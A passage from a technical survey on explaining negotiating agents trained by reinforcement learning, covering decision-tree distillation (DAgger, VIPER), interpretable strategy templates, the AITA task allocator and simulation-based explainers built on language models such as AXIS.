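The tree's error rate stays at 4% as long as it only describes logged states, but it can grow once someone lets the tree negotiate, for instance to see whether it earns as much as the original agent. Suppose a seller concedes $1 with six rounds left. The policy would offer $42 and probably close the deal. The one-question tree offers $38, and the negotiation continues with a reluctant seller and a low bid already made. The policy never gets into this situation, so its log contains no examples of what to do next.

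*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quantifies this problem. If a copy errs with probability *ε* in the states that the original visits, it can make as many as *T*²*ε* mistakes on average over *T* steps when it acts for itself. With an error rate of 4% and ten rounds, it could average up to four mistakes per negotiation, compared with 0.4 if errors did not compound. Many copies do better than this worst case.

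Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), changes which states go into the log. The first tree learns from the policy's own negotiations. Then the tree negotiates, while the policy only supplies the move it would have made in each state the tree reaches. The developer adds these states to the old ones, fits a new tree to all of them and repeats. Under the conditions of Ross and colleagues' proof, the expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to *T* instead of *T*².

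Later experiments support the remedy. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) copied networks trained by reinforcement learning into about 40,000 smaller policies, including trees, linear formulas and small networks. Copies made with DAgger outperformed those made with plain imitation on simple control tasks and simulated robots.

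### VIPER

DAgger treats all mistakes alike, although some cost far more than others. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, construct a task in which one copy matches the original's move in every state but one and earns nothing, while another copy matches almost none of the moves and earns nearly the maximum. Their method, VIPER, therefore adds a weight for each state. Applied to a negotiating agent, it would run as follows:

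1. Let the current tree conduct a batch of negotiations. (In the first round, the policy itself conducts them.)
2. Record every state that comes up, together with the move the policy would make there, and add these pairs to the collection from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a new sample from the collection, in which a state's chance of selection is proportional to its weight.
4. Fit a tree to the sample with CART.
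5. After a set number of rounds, try the trees in fresh negotiations and keep the best.

The weight is

*w*(*s*) = *V*(*s*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*),

where *V*(*s*) is the return the policy can expect from state *s*, and the minimum is the return after the worst available move. In the state where the agent offered $38, the rollouts gave 8.0 for $38 and 7.6 for $42, so if these are the only two moves, the weight is 0.4. Now take the last round, in which the policy offers $42. Suppose the seller would accept $42 with a probability of 95% and $38 with a probability of 20%. The two offers are then worth 7.6 and 2.4, and the weight is 5.2. The last-round state is 13 times as likely to enter the sample, so CART works harder to get it right.

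For reinforcement learning algorithms that do not estimate *Q*, Bastani and colleagues substitute the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to each move. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) instead weights each state by the margin between the network's scores for the two highest-scoring moves, so states where those scores are nearly equal get little weight.

The weights suit a developer who wants the tree to earn as much as the network, but they are less useful to the manager. The manager asked about the choice between $38 and $42 with six rounds left, which makes a difference of only 40 cents, so a small tree can get it wrong and still earn almost as much. If the tree is only meant to explain, there is a good argument for leaving out the weights and fitting the tree to the states the policy visits.

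The trees VIPER produced in 2018 were small for how well they performed. On the video game Pong, a tree of 769 nodes (questions and leaves together) achieved the perfect score of 21, for which DAgger needed 7,967 nodes. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger 3,459. A single question with two leaves was enough to balance a pole on a moving cart. For a simulated running robot, a tree of 9,757 nodes scored 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189.

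Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because software can prove how they will behave. In a simplified Pong with a single paddle, VIPER produced a tree of 31 nodes that played perfectly in 50 test games. A solver then found a starting position, with the ball near the edge of the screen, from which the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. After the researchers added one question at the top of the tree, the solver proved that the repaired tree never loses. For a negotiating agent, the same kind of check could search for any state in which the tree's offer exceeds the budget.

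But the flaw that the solver found was in the tree and not in the original network, and a tree could just as easily lack a flaw that the network has. Farooq and Iqbal prove that if a tree does something forbidden with probability *p*, the policy does it with probability at most *p* + *Hε*, where *H* is the number of steps and *ε* is the share of states in which the two disagree. For ten rounds and a fidelity of 96%, *Hε* is 0.4, so a proof that the tree never breaks its budget would guarantee only that the agent breaks it in at most 40% of negotiations. Farooq and Iqbal's own bound came out above 100%, so they also ran the original networks 10,000 times. The three safety measures they compared were within 0.6 percentage points of the trees' values. An auditor who relies on a proof about a tree should ask for a similar test of the policy.

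### Size, earnings and fidelity

Recent decision trees score close to the networks they imitate on easy tasks but well below them on hard ones. Ringer and Tokic fitted trees with up to 1,024 leaves to networks trained on ten standard tasks, five of which are shown here. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Network's average score | Tree's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 | 488 |
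| Driving a weak car up a hill | −101 | −102 |
| Landing a spacecraft with variable thrust | 262 | 236 |
| Running (simulated robot) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walking (simulated robot) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

*DiPRL* (2026) reports a similar pattern for VIPER. VIPER's tree matched the network at balancing a pole but scored 164 to the network's 283 in a spacecraft landing task, and 0.55 to its 0.97 in a small grid world with a locked door.

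Nobody can take in 1,024 leaves, so Ringer and Tokic also tried to shrink the trees. Their most successful method counts how often the tree uses each node, removes the least-used nodes and keeps the change only if the average score stays above a set minimum. For the spacecraft with variable thrust, the full tree reached 89.8% of the network's score, and a version with 32 leaves, which would fit on a page, reached 78.4%. Some larger trees did worse than the 32-leaf version, with those of about 120 leaves reaching only 52% to 62%. Cutting the 32-leaf tree to 31 leaves lowered its result to 63.9%. Scores also varied widely between runs, so the 78.4% may be partly luck.

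All these figures measure earnings, which can be a poor guide to fidelity. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained a network to switch connections in a simulated power grid and copied it into a tree with 100 leaves. The tree chose the network's preferred move in 78.3% of test states, but it earned an average reward of 5,584 against the network's 4,530. One likely reason for the higher reward is that the network picked its moves partly at random, while the tree always made the same move in the same state. The tree also relied mostly on how the grid was connected, whereas the network relied mostly on how heavily the lines were loaded. An operator might reasonably prefer the tree, but it explains the network poorly because it often gives the wrong move and uses different information even where their moves agree.

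Researchers who fit trees often care most about how well the tree performs the task. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) monitored the fidelity of a tree with at most seven questions per path, but judged it mainly by whether it could keep a machine balanced for 1,000 steps in each of 50 consecutive trials. For an auditor, fidelity matters most, because a tree that bargains well without imitating the agent can't reliably explain why the agent offered $38.

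Whether a well-known criticism of imitation applies depends on the same difference in purpose. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) tested VIPER on a grid world where the best policy often passes through the right-hand side. VIPER used several leaves for that area, although its small tree never went there when it chose the actions itself. *SPOT* (2025) concludes that imitating the network can be counterproductive, and that it may be better to train a tree directly for high returns. That makes sense for someone who wants a negotiator whose policy is itself a readable tree. For someone who has to explain an existing agent, the leaves for the right-hand side are useful because they describe places where that agent goes.

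Better fitting methods can increase a tree's fidelity without making it larger. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* reports that MoËT, which divides the states among several trees, achieved higher fidelity and higher reward than VIPER. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) compared trees with 3, 7, 15 and 31 questions. Given enough questions, lopsided trees, grown step by step where more detail was useful, came closer to the network's reward than full trees with the same number of questions. The method in *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (2021) lets users set both a size limit and a fidelity target, which makes the trade-off between size and fidelity explicit.

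### Several issues and a long history

Real negotiations are more complicated than the example, where the agent has two possible offers and a rule with two conditions. Each leaf names one offer, so a tree can produce no more different offers than it has leaves. A contract with six optional clauses allows 2⁶, or 64, offers. Three issues with five options each allow 125, and a 32-leaf tree could reproduce at most about a quarter of them. If the price is continuous, each leaf has to hold a formula or a rounded figure, and the fidelity formula needs a tolerance, such as counting two offers as equal if they are within $1 of each other.

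The problem is smaller if the network makes only part of the decision. In the contract negotiator of Sunder and colleagues, the network chooses only how many clauses to change, so a tree has to imitate a choice among at most seven numbers rather than 64 offers. Sunder and colleagues also drew a decision tree for one of their trained agents, a selector that chooses which of four other negotiators should make the next move. They looked at how often it picked each one and found that it started with a selfish negotiator, moved on to more generous ones to secure a deal, and never used the most selfish one. Drawing a tree from observed choices is less exact than fitting one and measuring its fidelity, but a manager could understand this tree at once.

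A long history adds to the number of inputs. After ten rounds of bargaining over one price, the two sides may have exchanged 20 offers, and with three issues the state contains 60 values. Kohler and colleagues found that the number of state variables was the best predictor of how easy their well-performing copies were to read. But leaving out the history can make the tree a less accurate copy. If the policy responds to the seller's earlier concessions but the tree receives only the latest asking price, the tree must give the same answer whenever that price is the same, even when the policy's answers differ. *The act of remembering* (2020) cites a 1994 proof that the best policy without memory can be arbitrarily worse than the best one that uses the full history.

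A better approach is to summarise the history in a few useful quantities, such as the seller's last concession. In the example, this is $3, the difference between the previous asking price of $47 and the current one of $44. Each test in a CART tree compares one input with a fixed number, so a tree given only the two prices could not test their difference directly. It would need a series of tests, such as whether the old price was above $46 and the new one below $44.50, to approximate a single test of the concession.

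Such summaries can raise fidelity considerably. Farooq and Iqbal used decision trees to copy the policies of five simulated drones trained by reinforcement learning to capture targets together while exchanging messages. With the 14 raw inputs, the trees reached a fidelity of 78.2%. With 50 summary quantities, such as the distance to the nearest target, they reached 97.9% at the same depth. Fidelity also rose with depth, the number of questions on the longest path, from 91.2% at depth 10 to 95.4% at depth 12, 97.9% at depth 15 and 98.3% at depth 20. But the last increase, of 0.4 points, took the trees from about 1,800 questions each to about 4,200.

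Whether 1,800 questions are too many depends on what the reader wants to know. Kohler and colleagues distinguish between following a single decision and reading the whole policy. A manager who asks about one offer has to follow at most 15 questions, which is tedious but possible, while an auditor who wants the whole strategy would have to read all 1,800. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same objection to VIPER's larger trees, because people cannot work through them themselves even though one can always list the rules behind a move. These researchers are also mostly guessing at how large a tree ordinary readers can manage. Kohler and colleagues measured readability by a program's running time and file size. Ringer and Tokic counted leaves, and they call for studies with users.

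Farooq and Iqbal suggest a compromise for auditors. They keep the large tree for software to check and extract branches of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to dangerous outcomes, in their case collisions. For a purchasing agent, the equivalent would be the paths that end in offers above the budget. In the example, where the budget is $40, one of these paths asks only whether fewer than four rounds are left, because the agent then always offers $42.

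## The case for strategies written as readable rules from the start

Even an accurate fitted tree is separate from the agent, so somebody has to keep checking that the two match. The alternative is to build an agent whose policy people can read directly.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls for interpretable models wherever a decision can seriously harm someone, as in bail, parole and medicine. She argues that an explanation of an opaque model is a separate model and must differ from it somewhere, because otherwise the explanation could replace the original. An explanation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten. A reader cannot tell whether it is wrong in their case, and so has no good reason to trust either model.

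Even a copy that reproduces every output of a model can explain those outputs wrongly, because it may use different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that does not. A tree fitted to the buyer's agent could mislead in the same way. If the agent's principal sets large budgets mainly for negotiations with plenty of time, the tree could predict many of the $38 offers from the budget, even though the budget has no effect on them.

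Rudin rejects the usual objection that readable models perform worse, at least for data in which each column means something to a person. On records from one Florida county, a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 inputs. When she helped to predict faults in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed accuracy by at most 1%, and the larger gains came from understanding the model well enough to correct the data. She expects such results because finite data usually allow many different models that are almost equally accurate, and a large enough collection of them probably includes a readable one.

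Rudin concedes that finding a readable model that performs well takes more computation and expertise than training a network. She thinks the effort is worthwhile when errors have serious consequences, and suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well. A weaker version would only require firms to report how well readable models perform. For a purchasing agent, that would mean publishing a rule-based negotiator's earnings alongside the network's, which seems reasonable for a principal to request even if it isn't required.

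Her evidence comes from single predictions, though, and a negotiator makes a series of moves against someone who reacts to them. A numerical bidder's state does resemble her favourable case, since time left and the last concession are quantities with an obvious meaning, but the conversation that a language model conditions on does not.

### Readable tactics with learned settings

Nobody needs machine learning to get a readable negotiator. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), a tournament among several kinds of negotiating program, includes one that runs entirely on hand-written formulas. Before its last turn, it accepts an offer that reaches the threshold

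*θ*(*τ*) = *F* + (*G* − *F*)(1 − *τ*/*T*)^*γ*,

where *G* is the agent's target, *F* is a floor set somewhat above its reservation value, *τ* is the number of turns used out of *T*, and *γ* is a number greater than 1. The accompanying text describes a threshold that falls slowly at first and quickly as turns run out. The printed formula does the opposite. With *γ* = 2, the threshold has already come three-quarters of the way down at half-time. Anyone with a calculator can catch that discrepancy, which would be much harder to find if a network produced the threshold.

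Someone has to choose *γ* in such formulas, and a value that suits one kind of opponent may suit another badly. In a strategy template, people choose the form of the rule and a learning algorithm chooses its settings. In *Learnable Strategies for Bilateral Agent Negotiation over Multiple Issues*, Bagga, Paoletti and Stathis (2020) used reinforcement learning to set only one part of their templates, a threshold. A separate search fixed the other settings once, during training. In *Deep Learnable Strategy Templates for Multi-Issue Bilateral Negotiation* (2022), they used reinforcement learning for all the settings.

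Their template divides the negotiation into phases. Time *t* runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline, and *U*(*ω*) is the value to the agent of the counterparty's offer *ω*. The acceptance rule for phase *i* is:

if *tᵢ* ≤ *t* < *tᵢ*₊₁, accept *ω* when *U*(*ω*) ≥ the highest threshold among the tactics switched on in phase *i*.

The library contains four acceptance tactics, each of which supplies a threshold.

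| Tactic | The offer must be worth at least |
|---|---|
| Next bid | what the agent's own next bid would be worth to it |
| Quantile, *Q*(*a*·*t* + *b*) | as much as a given share of the counterparty's offers so far |
| Fixed threshold, *u* | a constant |
| Dynamic threshold, *ū* | a number that a network computes during the negotiation |

For example, 60% of the offers received so far are at or below *Q*(0.6). The settings *a* and *b* determine how this share changes over time.

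If the agent rejects an offer, a second template picks its counteroffer. Under one tactic, called Boulware, the agent concedes little until shortly before the deadline. Under another, it takes the counterparty's last offer and changes the issue that matters least to the agent. The agent can also pick a random bid worth more than *ū*, or a bid that neither side could improve on without hurting the other. To find that last kind of bid, the agent estimates the counterparty's preferences by counting how often each option appears in the counterparty's offers.

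The developer fixes the number of phases and the available tactics. One network computes *ū*. Two others, one for accepting offers and one for bidding, set the length of each phase, switch tactics on or off, and choose values such as *a* and *b*. All three first learn to imitate existing negotiating agents. A reinforcement learning algorithm, DDPG, then adjusts them, using another network to estimate how much reward a given choice of settings will bring.

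### The rule for planning a party

One of the test scenarios is called Party. Two people have to agree on six issues, including the food, the music and the cleaning up, and there are 3,072 possible deals. Bagga and colleagues print the acceptance rule that their agent learned:

- For *t* from 0 to 0.0361, accept if *U*(*ω*) ≥ max(*Q*(0.22 − 0.20*t*), *ū*).
- For *t* from 0.0361 to 1, accept if *U*(*ω*) ≥ max(*u*, *Q*(0.64 − 0.10*t*)).

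Negotiations lasted up to three minutes, so the opening phase takes about six and a half seconds. After that, an offer has to reach the fixed threshold *u* and compare well with the counterparty's earlier offers. The required share starts at about 64% and falls gradually to 54% by the deadline.

Suppose that *u* is 0.60 and half the time has gone, so the required share is 59%. The counterparty has made ten offers, six of them worth 0.50 or less to the agent, with the best of those six worth exactly 0.50. The quantile threshold is then 0.50. A new offer worth 0.58 passes that test but fails the fixed one, and the principal could receive this explanation:

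> The agent rejected the offer because it was worth 0.58 to you, below the fixed minimum of 0.60. The offer did compare well enough with the other side's earlier offers.

This explanation is faithful because the software made exactly these two comparisons. No copy of the agent is involved, so an auditor doesn't have to measure how closely one matches it. The rule also means that, after the opening seconds, the agent itself never accepts an offer worth less than *u*.

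An auditor can also find weaknesses by reading the rules. If a counterparty began with many terrible offers, the quantile would fall and a mediocre offer would then rank high, leaving only *u* to stop the agent from accepting it. In a grocery-shopping scenario, the learned rule for the middle phase, from *t* = 0.2164 to 0.3379, contains *Q*(1.40 − 0.60*t*). The value in brackets is between about 1.20 and 1.27 in that phase, although no share can exceed 1. Presumably the software treats it as 1, in which case an offer has to match the best one so far. An auditor who reads the rule can see that this should be checked.

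Readable rules have a drawback in bargaining that they lack in Rudin's cases. She replies to the worry that people will game a published model by arguing that a good model rewards real improvement, as when someone raises a credit score by becoming more creditworthy. But a seller who learns the buyer's threshold can charge more without improving anything. A firm would therefore want its managers and auditors to be able to read the rules, while keeping them secret from its suppliers.

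### What the rule leaves unexplained

The dynamic threshold *ū* comes from a network, and the template does nothing to make that network readable. An auditor can log that *ū* stood at 0.72 when an offer failed, but not why it stood at 0.72 rather than 0.65. How much this matters varies a great deal between scenarios. In Party, *ū* is part of the acceptance rule for only the first 3.6% of the time. In a scenario about choosing an outfit, it is part of the rule for 20% of the time, and in the grocery scenario for 88%. (It decides the outcome only when it is the highest of the thresholds in use.)

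The network that sets *ū* could hide strange behaviour. Its inputs include the value of the latest offer and the average and spread of the earlier ones. If training happened to favour this, the network could raise *ū* after a large concession, and the printed rule would look the same as before. The quantile tactic also makes the agent demand more from a counterparty whose earlier offers were good, but anyone who reads the printed rule can see that. A designer could rule out the hidden version by removing *ū* from the menu, though Bagga and colleagues do not report how much this would hurt the agent's results.

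The networks that choose the settings are equally opaque. Nobody can tell from the rule why the opening phase in Party ends at 0.0361. In the 2022 version, the settings can also change between negotiations, so an auditor needs a record of the rule in force when the disputed offer arrived. The 2020 version is easier to audit in this respect because its template settings are fixed after training.

A readable rule also does not show what training rewarded. In the 2022 version, the reward for acceptance decisions is −1 for any agreement worth more to the counterparty than to the agent. A deal worth 0.8 to the agent and 0.9 to the counterparty therefore earns −1, although many principals would gladly sign it. The Party rule does not include this preference, so an auditor has to ask for the reward as well.

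### How well the template agents bargain

Bagga and colleagues tested the 2022 agent in 1,200 negotiations among five agents, four of which had been its teachers. They then tested it against entrants from the 2017 and 2018 Automated Negotiating Agents Competitions, in two tournaments of 29,120 negotiations each, over eight scenarios. The figures below are average values per negotiation on a scale from 0 to 1, including negotiations that ended without a deal.

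| Test | 2022 template agent | 2020 template agent | Best other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Holiday | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Party | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Eight scenarios, 2017 entrants | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Eight scenarios, 2018 entrants | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

Much of the advantage seems to come from closing deals. One of the teachers, AgentGG, earned as much per agreement as the 2022 agent in all three of the smaller tests, but it reached agreement only 67% to 78% of the time, against 87% to 100%. (AgentGG also had to work with uncertain information about its own side's preferences, which makes the comparison a little unfair.)

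These results show that an agent confined to readable tactics could beat strong competitors, though the competitors were already four or five years old in 2022. To find out whether readability reduces performance, one would have to train a network with the same data and rewards but no template, and see whether it earned more. Rudin's claim that there is often no trade-off is therefore plausible for numerical bidders but untested here. The 2022 agent also beat the 2020 one in every row, so making the settings flexible may well have improved performance while making the agent somewhat harder to audit.

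### Turning the formula into English

A manager without technical training cannot read max(*u*, *Q*(0.64 − 0.10*t*)). Bagga and Stathis (2023), in *Towards Explainable Strategy Templates using NLP Transformers*, propose a procedure that translates such rules into sentences, and illustrate it with the Party strategy:

1. Parse the formula. Software for symbolic mathematics separates it into variables, constants, functions and operators, and records how they fit together.
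2. Interpret the parts. A language-processing program assigns each part a meaning, so the interval from 0 to 0.0361 becomes the first 3.61% of the session.
3. Produce basic sentences by fixed rules. "Max", for instance, becomes "the greater value between X and Y".
4. Have GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, rewrite these sentences in more natural English.
5. Adapt the result to the audience. An expert gets a version with the symbols, and a layperson gets a simpler one.
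6. Validate the text and revise it where necessary.

The first three steps are mechanical, and a programmer can test them. GPT-4 then rewrites the result freely, so the final sentence is no longer guaranteed to match the rule. Catching errors therefore depends on the validation, which was a manual review of worked examples. Bagga and Stathis add that BERT, an older language model, could check whether the meaning stayed the same. They report no error rate and no test with readers, and they describe the work as preliminary.

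Their own example shows why more checking is necessary. The layperson's sentence for the opening phase of Party describes a check that "our offer's value is at least as good as another number we determine", but *U*(*ω*) in the formula is the value of the counterparty's offer. A principal who took the sentence literally would think the agent was checking its own bids, when it was deciding whether to accept the counterparty's.

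The sentence is also too vague to use. "Another number we determine" could describe almost any threshold, including one that a network computes for reasons nobody knows. A plain translation of the later phase can keep much more of the content:

> After the first few seconds, the agent accepts an offer only if it is worth at least the fixed minimum and is at least as good as roughly 60% of the offers received so far.

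A person wrote that sentence by looking at the formula, and another person can check it the same way. The template's main benefit for translation is that it gives readers a short, exact text to compare with GPT-4's sentence, which may well contain an error. A network's weights don't provide such a text.

### AITA: answering an objection with the negotiation it would start

A readable rule shows why the agent rejected an offer, but not whether the alternative would have turned out better. In *Why Didn't You Allocate This Task to Them?*, Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati (2024) present AITA (AI Task Allocator), a program that uses its own calculations to answer the second question. AITA divides tasks among the members of a team by simulating how they would negotiate. It is not a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and it does not negotiate on anyone's behalf.

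Every person has a cost for every task, such as the time it would take them. AITA also takes part in the simulation, representing the team's overall performance. On its turn, each party proposes the remaining division of tasks with the lowest cost to itself, and the others accept or reject it. Delay raises the costs, because the simulation multiplies them by a factor at each step.

AITA solves this game backwards. It starts from the last proposal anyone could make and works out who would accept it. It uses that result to work out who would accept the proposal before it, and so on back to the first. The result is a division that everyone would rather accept than reject, given what would follow a rejection. Game theorists call the underlying set of strategies a subgame perfect equilibrium.

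In the main example, two people, numbered 0 and 1, share five tasks, which allows 2⁵, or 32, divisions. AITA proposes 01001, where each digit names the person who does the task in that position. Person 0 gets tasks 1, 3 and 4, and person 1 gets tasks 2 and 5. Person 1 considers task 5 about as much work as the other four together, and asks, "Why not 00001?" Under that division, person 1 would do task 5 and nothing else. AITA replies with the negotiation that would follow:

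| Proposer | Person 0's tasks | Person 1's tasks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 | Rejection |
| AITA | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 | Rejection |
| Person 0 | 1, 3 | 2, 4, 5 | Agreement |

Person 0 has good reason to hold out, since doing so cuts their work from four tasks to two. Person 1 ends up with tasks 2, 4 and 5 instead of 2 and 5, and is worse off by at least the cost of task 4. In words:

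> If you insist on doing only task 5, the others will refuse. The talks will end with you doing task 4 as well as the two tasks you have now.

This resembles an action counterfactual because it describes what would follow from another choice, but AITA uses the same costs and backward reasoning to choose the division and to justify it. If person 1's objection could lead to a division that had a lower cost for person 1 and that everyone would accept, the original search would have found and proposed it. The search proposed 01001 instead, so no such division exists, and AITA can always produce a negotiation that answers the objection. Zahedi and colleagues only sketch this proof. The answers also tend to be short. In simulations with two people and five projects, the longest answer had eight steps, although 31 were possible in theory.

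The guarantee depends on AITA having everyone's true costs. Each person needs to know only their own, and mistaken guesses about other people's costs are a main source of objections. If AITA has the wrong figure for person 0, it may predict that person 0 would reject a division they would in fact accept, and it will then tell person 1 that this division is impossible.

It also depends on everyone being rational in a narrow sense. People in the simulation accept a division exactly when holding out would leave them worse off. A real colleague might take on an extra task out of kindness, or refuse a good division because it felt insulting. Zahedi and colleagues exclude irrationality, deception and misuse from their analysis, and they expect a rational person to be convinced once the negotiation is laid out. Most of the students in their studies judged the proposed divisions fair, but that doesn't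 show whether the predicted negotiation is right. In a preprint with the same title, Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati (2020) add that AITA is truthful and does not exploit what people don't know about one another, but the person who receives the answer has to take this on trust.

For a purchasing agent, the assumption about costs is the hardest to meet. If the manager asks "why not $42?", an answer in AITA's style requires the seller's reservation price, which the seller has good reason to hide, so the agent would have to assume a figure. If it assumed that the seller would accept $38 when the true minimum was $41, its answer would faithfully report its calculation but be wrong about the seller.

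The agent in the $38 example makes no such calculation. A programmer could still attach a simulated negotiation to each of its offers, and the manager might even find it persuasive, but it would be the kind of separate explanation Rudin objects to. To get AITA's guarantee, a firm would have to use the simulation to choose the offers.

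## The case for explanations written by language models

A manager who wants to know about the $38 offer will probably write something like "Why so low? We need this item by Friday." Most of the methods above require a more exact question. RACCER needs the alternative offer as input, COViz compares two particular moves, and COUNTERPOL needs a target return. Somebody has to choose a method, turn the manager's message into the input it requires, and put the resulting numbers, chart or tree into words. People who favour explanations from language models want the model to do this.

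Managers also ask follow-up questions, and each may need a different method. "Why $38?" calls for a state counterfactual, "What would have happened at $42?" for rollouts, and "Does it treat every seller like this?" for a decision tree. In a conversation, the manager gets one answer to each question and need not know which method supplied it. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people preferred text to graphics whatever their expertise, but also evidence that text can lead people to rely too heavily on an AI system.

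People often confuse outside explainers with stated reasons. An outside explainer is a language model that explains another program's moves. The agent would have bid $38 without it. A stated reason is text in which a negotiator that is itself a language model explains its own move. That text may have helped produce the bid, but it isn't based on any test of what the policy does in other states.

### Sending the question to the right tool

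One kind of outside explainer uses existing methods for most of the analysis. *TalkToAgent* divides the work among five language-model roles, all filled by GPT-4.1 by default. A coordinator reads the question and chooses a tool. Some tools show which state variables influenced an action most, or which rewards the agent expects and when. Others simulate a different action, style of acting or strategy. For a new strategy, a coder writes a program, an evaluator checks that it does what the user asked, and a debugger suggests repairs. An explainer then describes the resulting charts in a short text.

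The researchers tested the system on a controller, trained by reinforcement learning, that pumps water between four connected tanks. The coordinator chose the right tool for 97.5% of 90 test questions with a few worked examples in its instructions, and for 96.6% without them. With the smallest model they tried, the figures were 88.7% and 85.0%. These figures measure how often questions reached the right tool, not whether the answers were true or useful. The researchers assessed the written explanations themselves, on a few examples, and the intended readers were engineers.

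The coordinator also has to translate the user's words into numbers, which is risky when the same word means different things in different fields. For a request such as "more conservative", *TalkToAgent* recalculates the series of actions as

*a*ₜ(new) = *a*ₜ₋₁(new) + *α*(*a*ₜ(old) − *a*ₜ₋₁(new)),

with *α* between 0 and 1. Take a buyer that offered $38, $40 and $43. If the new series also starts at $38 and *α* is 0.5, it becomes $38, $39 and $41. The bids now change more gradually, which is what an engineer means by conservative control of a pump. But a purchasing manager who asks for a more conservative bidder may want one that is less likely to lose the deal, and this one is more likely to lose it because it raises its bids more slowly. The software would work perfectly and answer the wrong question.

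Terra and colleagues give the language model less to do, using it only to turn a question into a database query. If a manager asked "When do you offer $38?", the query would collect every logged state in which the agent made that offer. A clustering program would group similar states, and a fixed template would list the conditions they share, perhaps "rounds left is high AND last concession is high". Terra and colleagues also tried having three language models write the summary, but the models left out some of the information and made errors in presenting the rest. The template's sentence is stiff, but it includes every condition that the clustering program passes on.

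### AXIS: a language model that runs its own tests

Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, give the language model much more to do. In their system, AXIS, the model decides which simulations to run and writes a causal explanation from the results. They tested it on simulated cars, where it works as follows:

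1. The user asks about a car's action at a particular time, such as "Why did vehicle 0 change lanes left?"
2. AXIS converts the record of the drive into text, in which sequences of steering and acceleration become named manoeuvres such as "give way".
3. The model chooses one query, or replies that it needs no more information.
4. The simulator makes the requested change and runs the scene to its end, with the other cars reacting under their own policies.
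5. AXIS converts the new run into text, including the rewards, and the model writes a provisional explanation.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat for up to ten rounds, and the model writes a final explanation from everything it has read.

There are four kinds of query. "What" looks up an agent's action at a given time, "what if" changes what an agent does from a given time onward, "remove" takes an agent out of the scene, and "add" puts one in. In one scenario, another car cut in front of vehicle 0 and braked, and vehicle 0 moved to the left lane. DeepSeek-R1 wrote that vehicle 0 had changed lanes only to avoid the other car, because it stayed in its lane when that car's manoeuvre was blocked and didn't need to change lanes when that car was removed.

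AXIS needs a simulator that can override an agent's moves and continue from there, but it does not need the policy's weights, so it could be used with a numerical bidder and an opponent model. Its tests used cars controlled by programs that plan by searching through possible moves, not by policies trained by reinforcement learning.

### The queries behind the $38 offer

For the manager's question about the $38 offer, an explainer of this kind might run four simulations:

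| Query | Result |
|---|---|
| What if the seller had come down by $1 instead of $3? | The agent offers $42 |
| What if the seller had come down by $3 with only three rounds left? | The agent offers $42 |
| What if the budget were $45? | The agent offers $38 |
| What if the agent had offered $42? | The seller accepts in 95 of 100 runs |

The "remove" query has no use when there is only one seller. If the agent were bargaining with two suppliers at once, removing one would show whether that supplier's price had affected the agent's bid to the other.

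The budget query is not one of the four kinds that AXIS provides, so a designer would have to add it. Without it, the model could find both of the agent's real conditions and still write that the agent was protecting a $50 budget, since no simulation would have contradicted this. The menu of queries therefore determines which false explanations the model is able to rule out. With the budget query included, it could write:

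> The agent offered $38 because the seller had just come down by $3 and six rounds were left. It would have offered $42 if the seller had come down by only $1, or if only three rounds had been left. Lowering your budget to $45 would not have changed the offer.

If the manager then asked, "So do sellers who concede more always get a lower offer?", the explainer could test concessions of $2, $4 and $5 at several points in the negotiation. The strongest argument for an outside explainer is that it can run new tests to answer a follow-up question, whereas a fixed report would need to contain the answer already.

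The final text can still go beyond the results. The model might summarise these runs as "the agent pushes harder when it senses weakness", which sounds natural but describes a mental process none of the simulations tested. AXIS does not check the final explanation against the runs, so a person has to catch any errors, as with the GPT-4 step in the template translation. An auditor should therefore ask for the list of queries and results along with the explanation.

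### How AXIS performed

Gyevnár and colleagues had five language models write explanations for ten driving scenarios with a total of 22 questions, both with and without the simulator. Another language model, Claude 3.5, rated each explanation's correctness from 1 to 5 by comparing it with an expert's description of the scene. It also used the explanation to predict a car's goal and next manoeuvre, choosing from four options for each.

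In the table, the figure before each arrow is for the model alone, and the figure after it is for the same model with AXIS.

| Model writing the explanation | Correctness (1–5) | Goal predicted | Next manoeuvre predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
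| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
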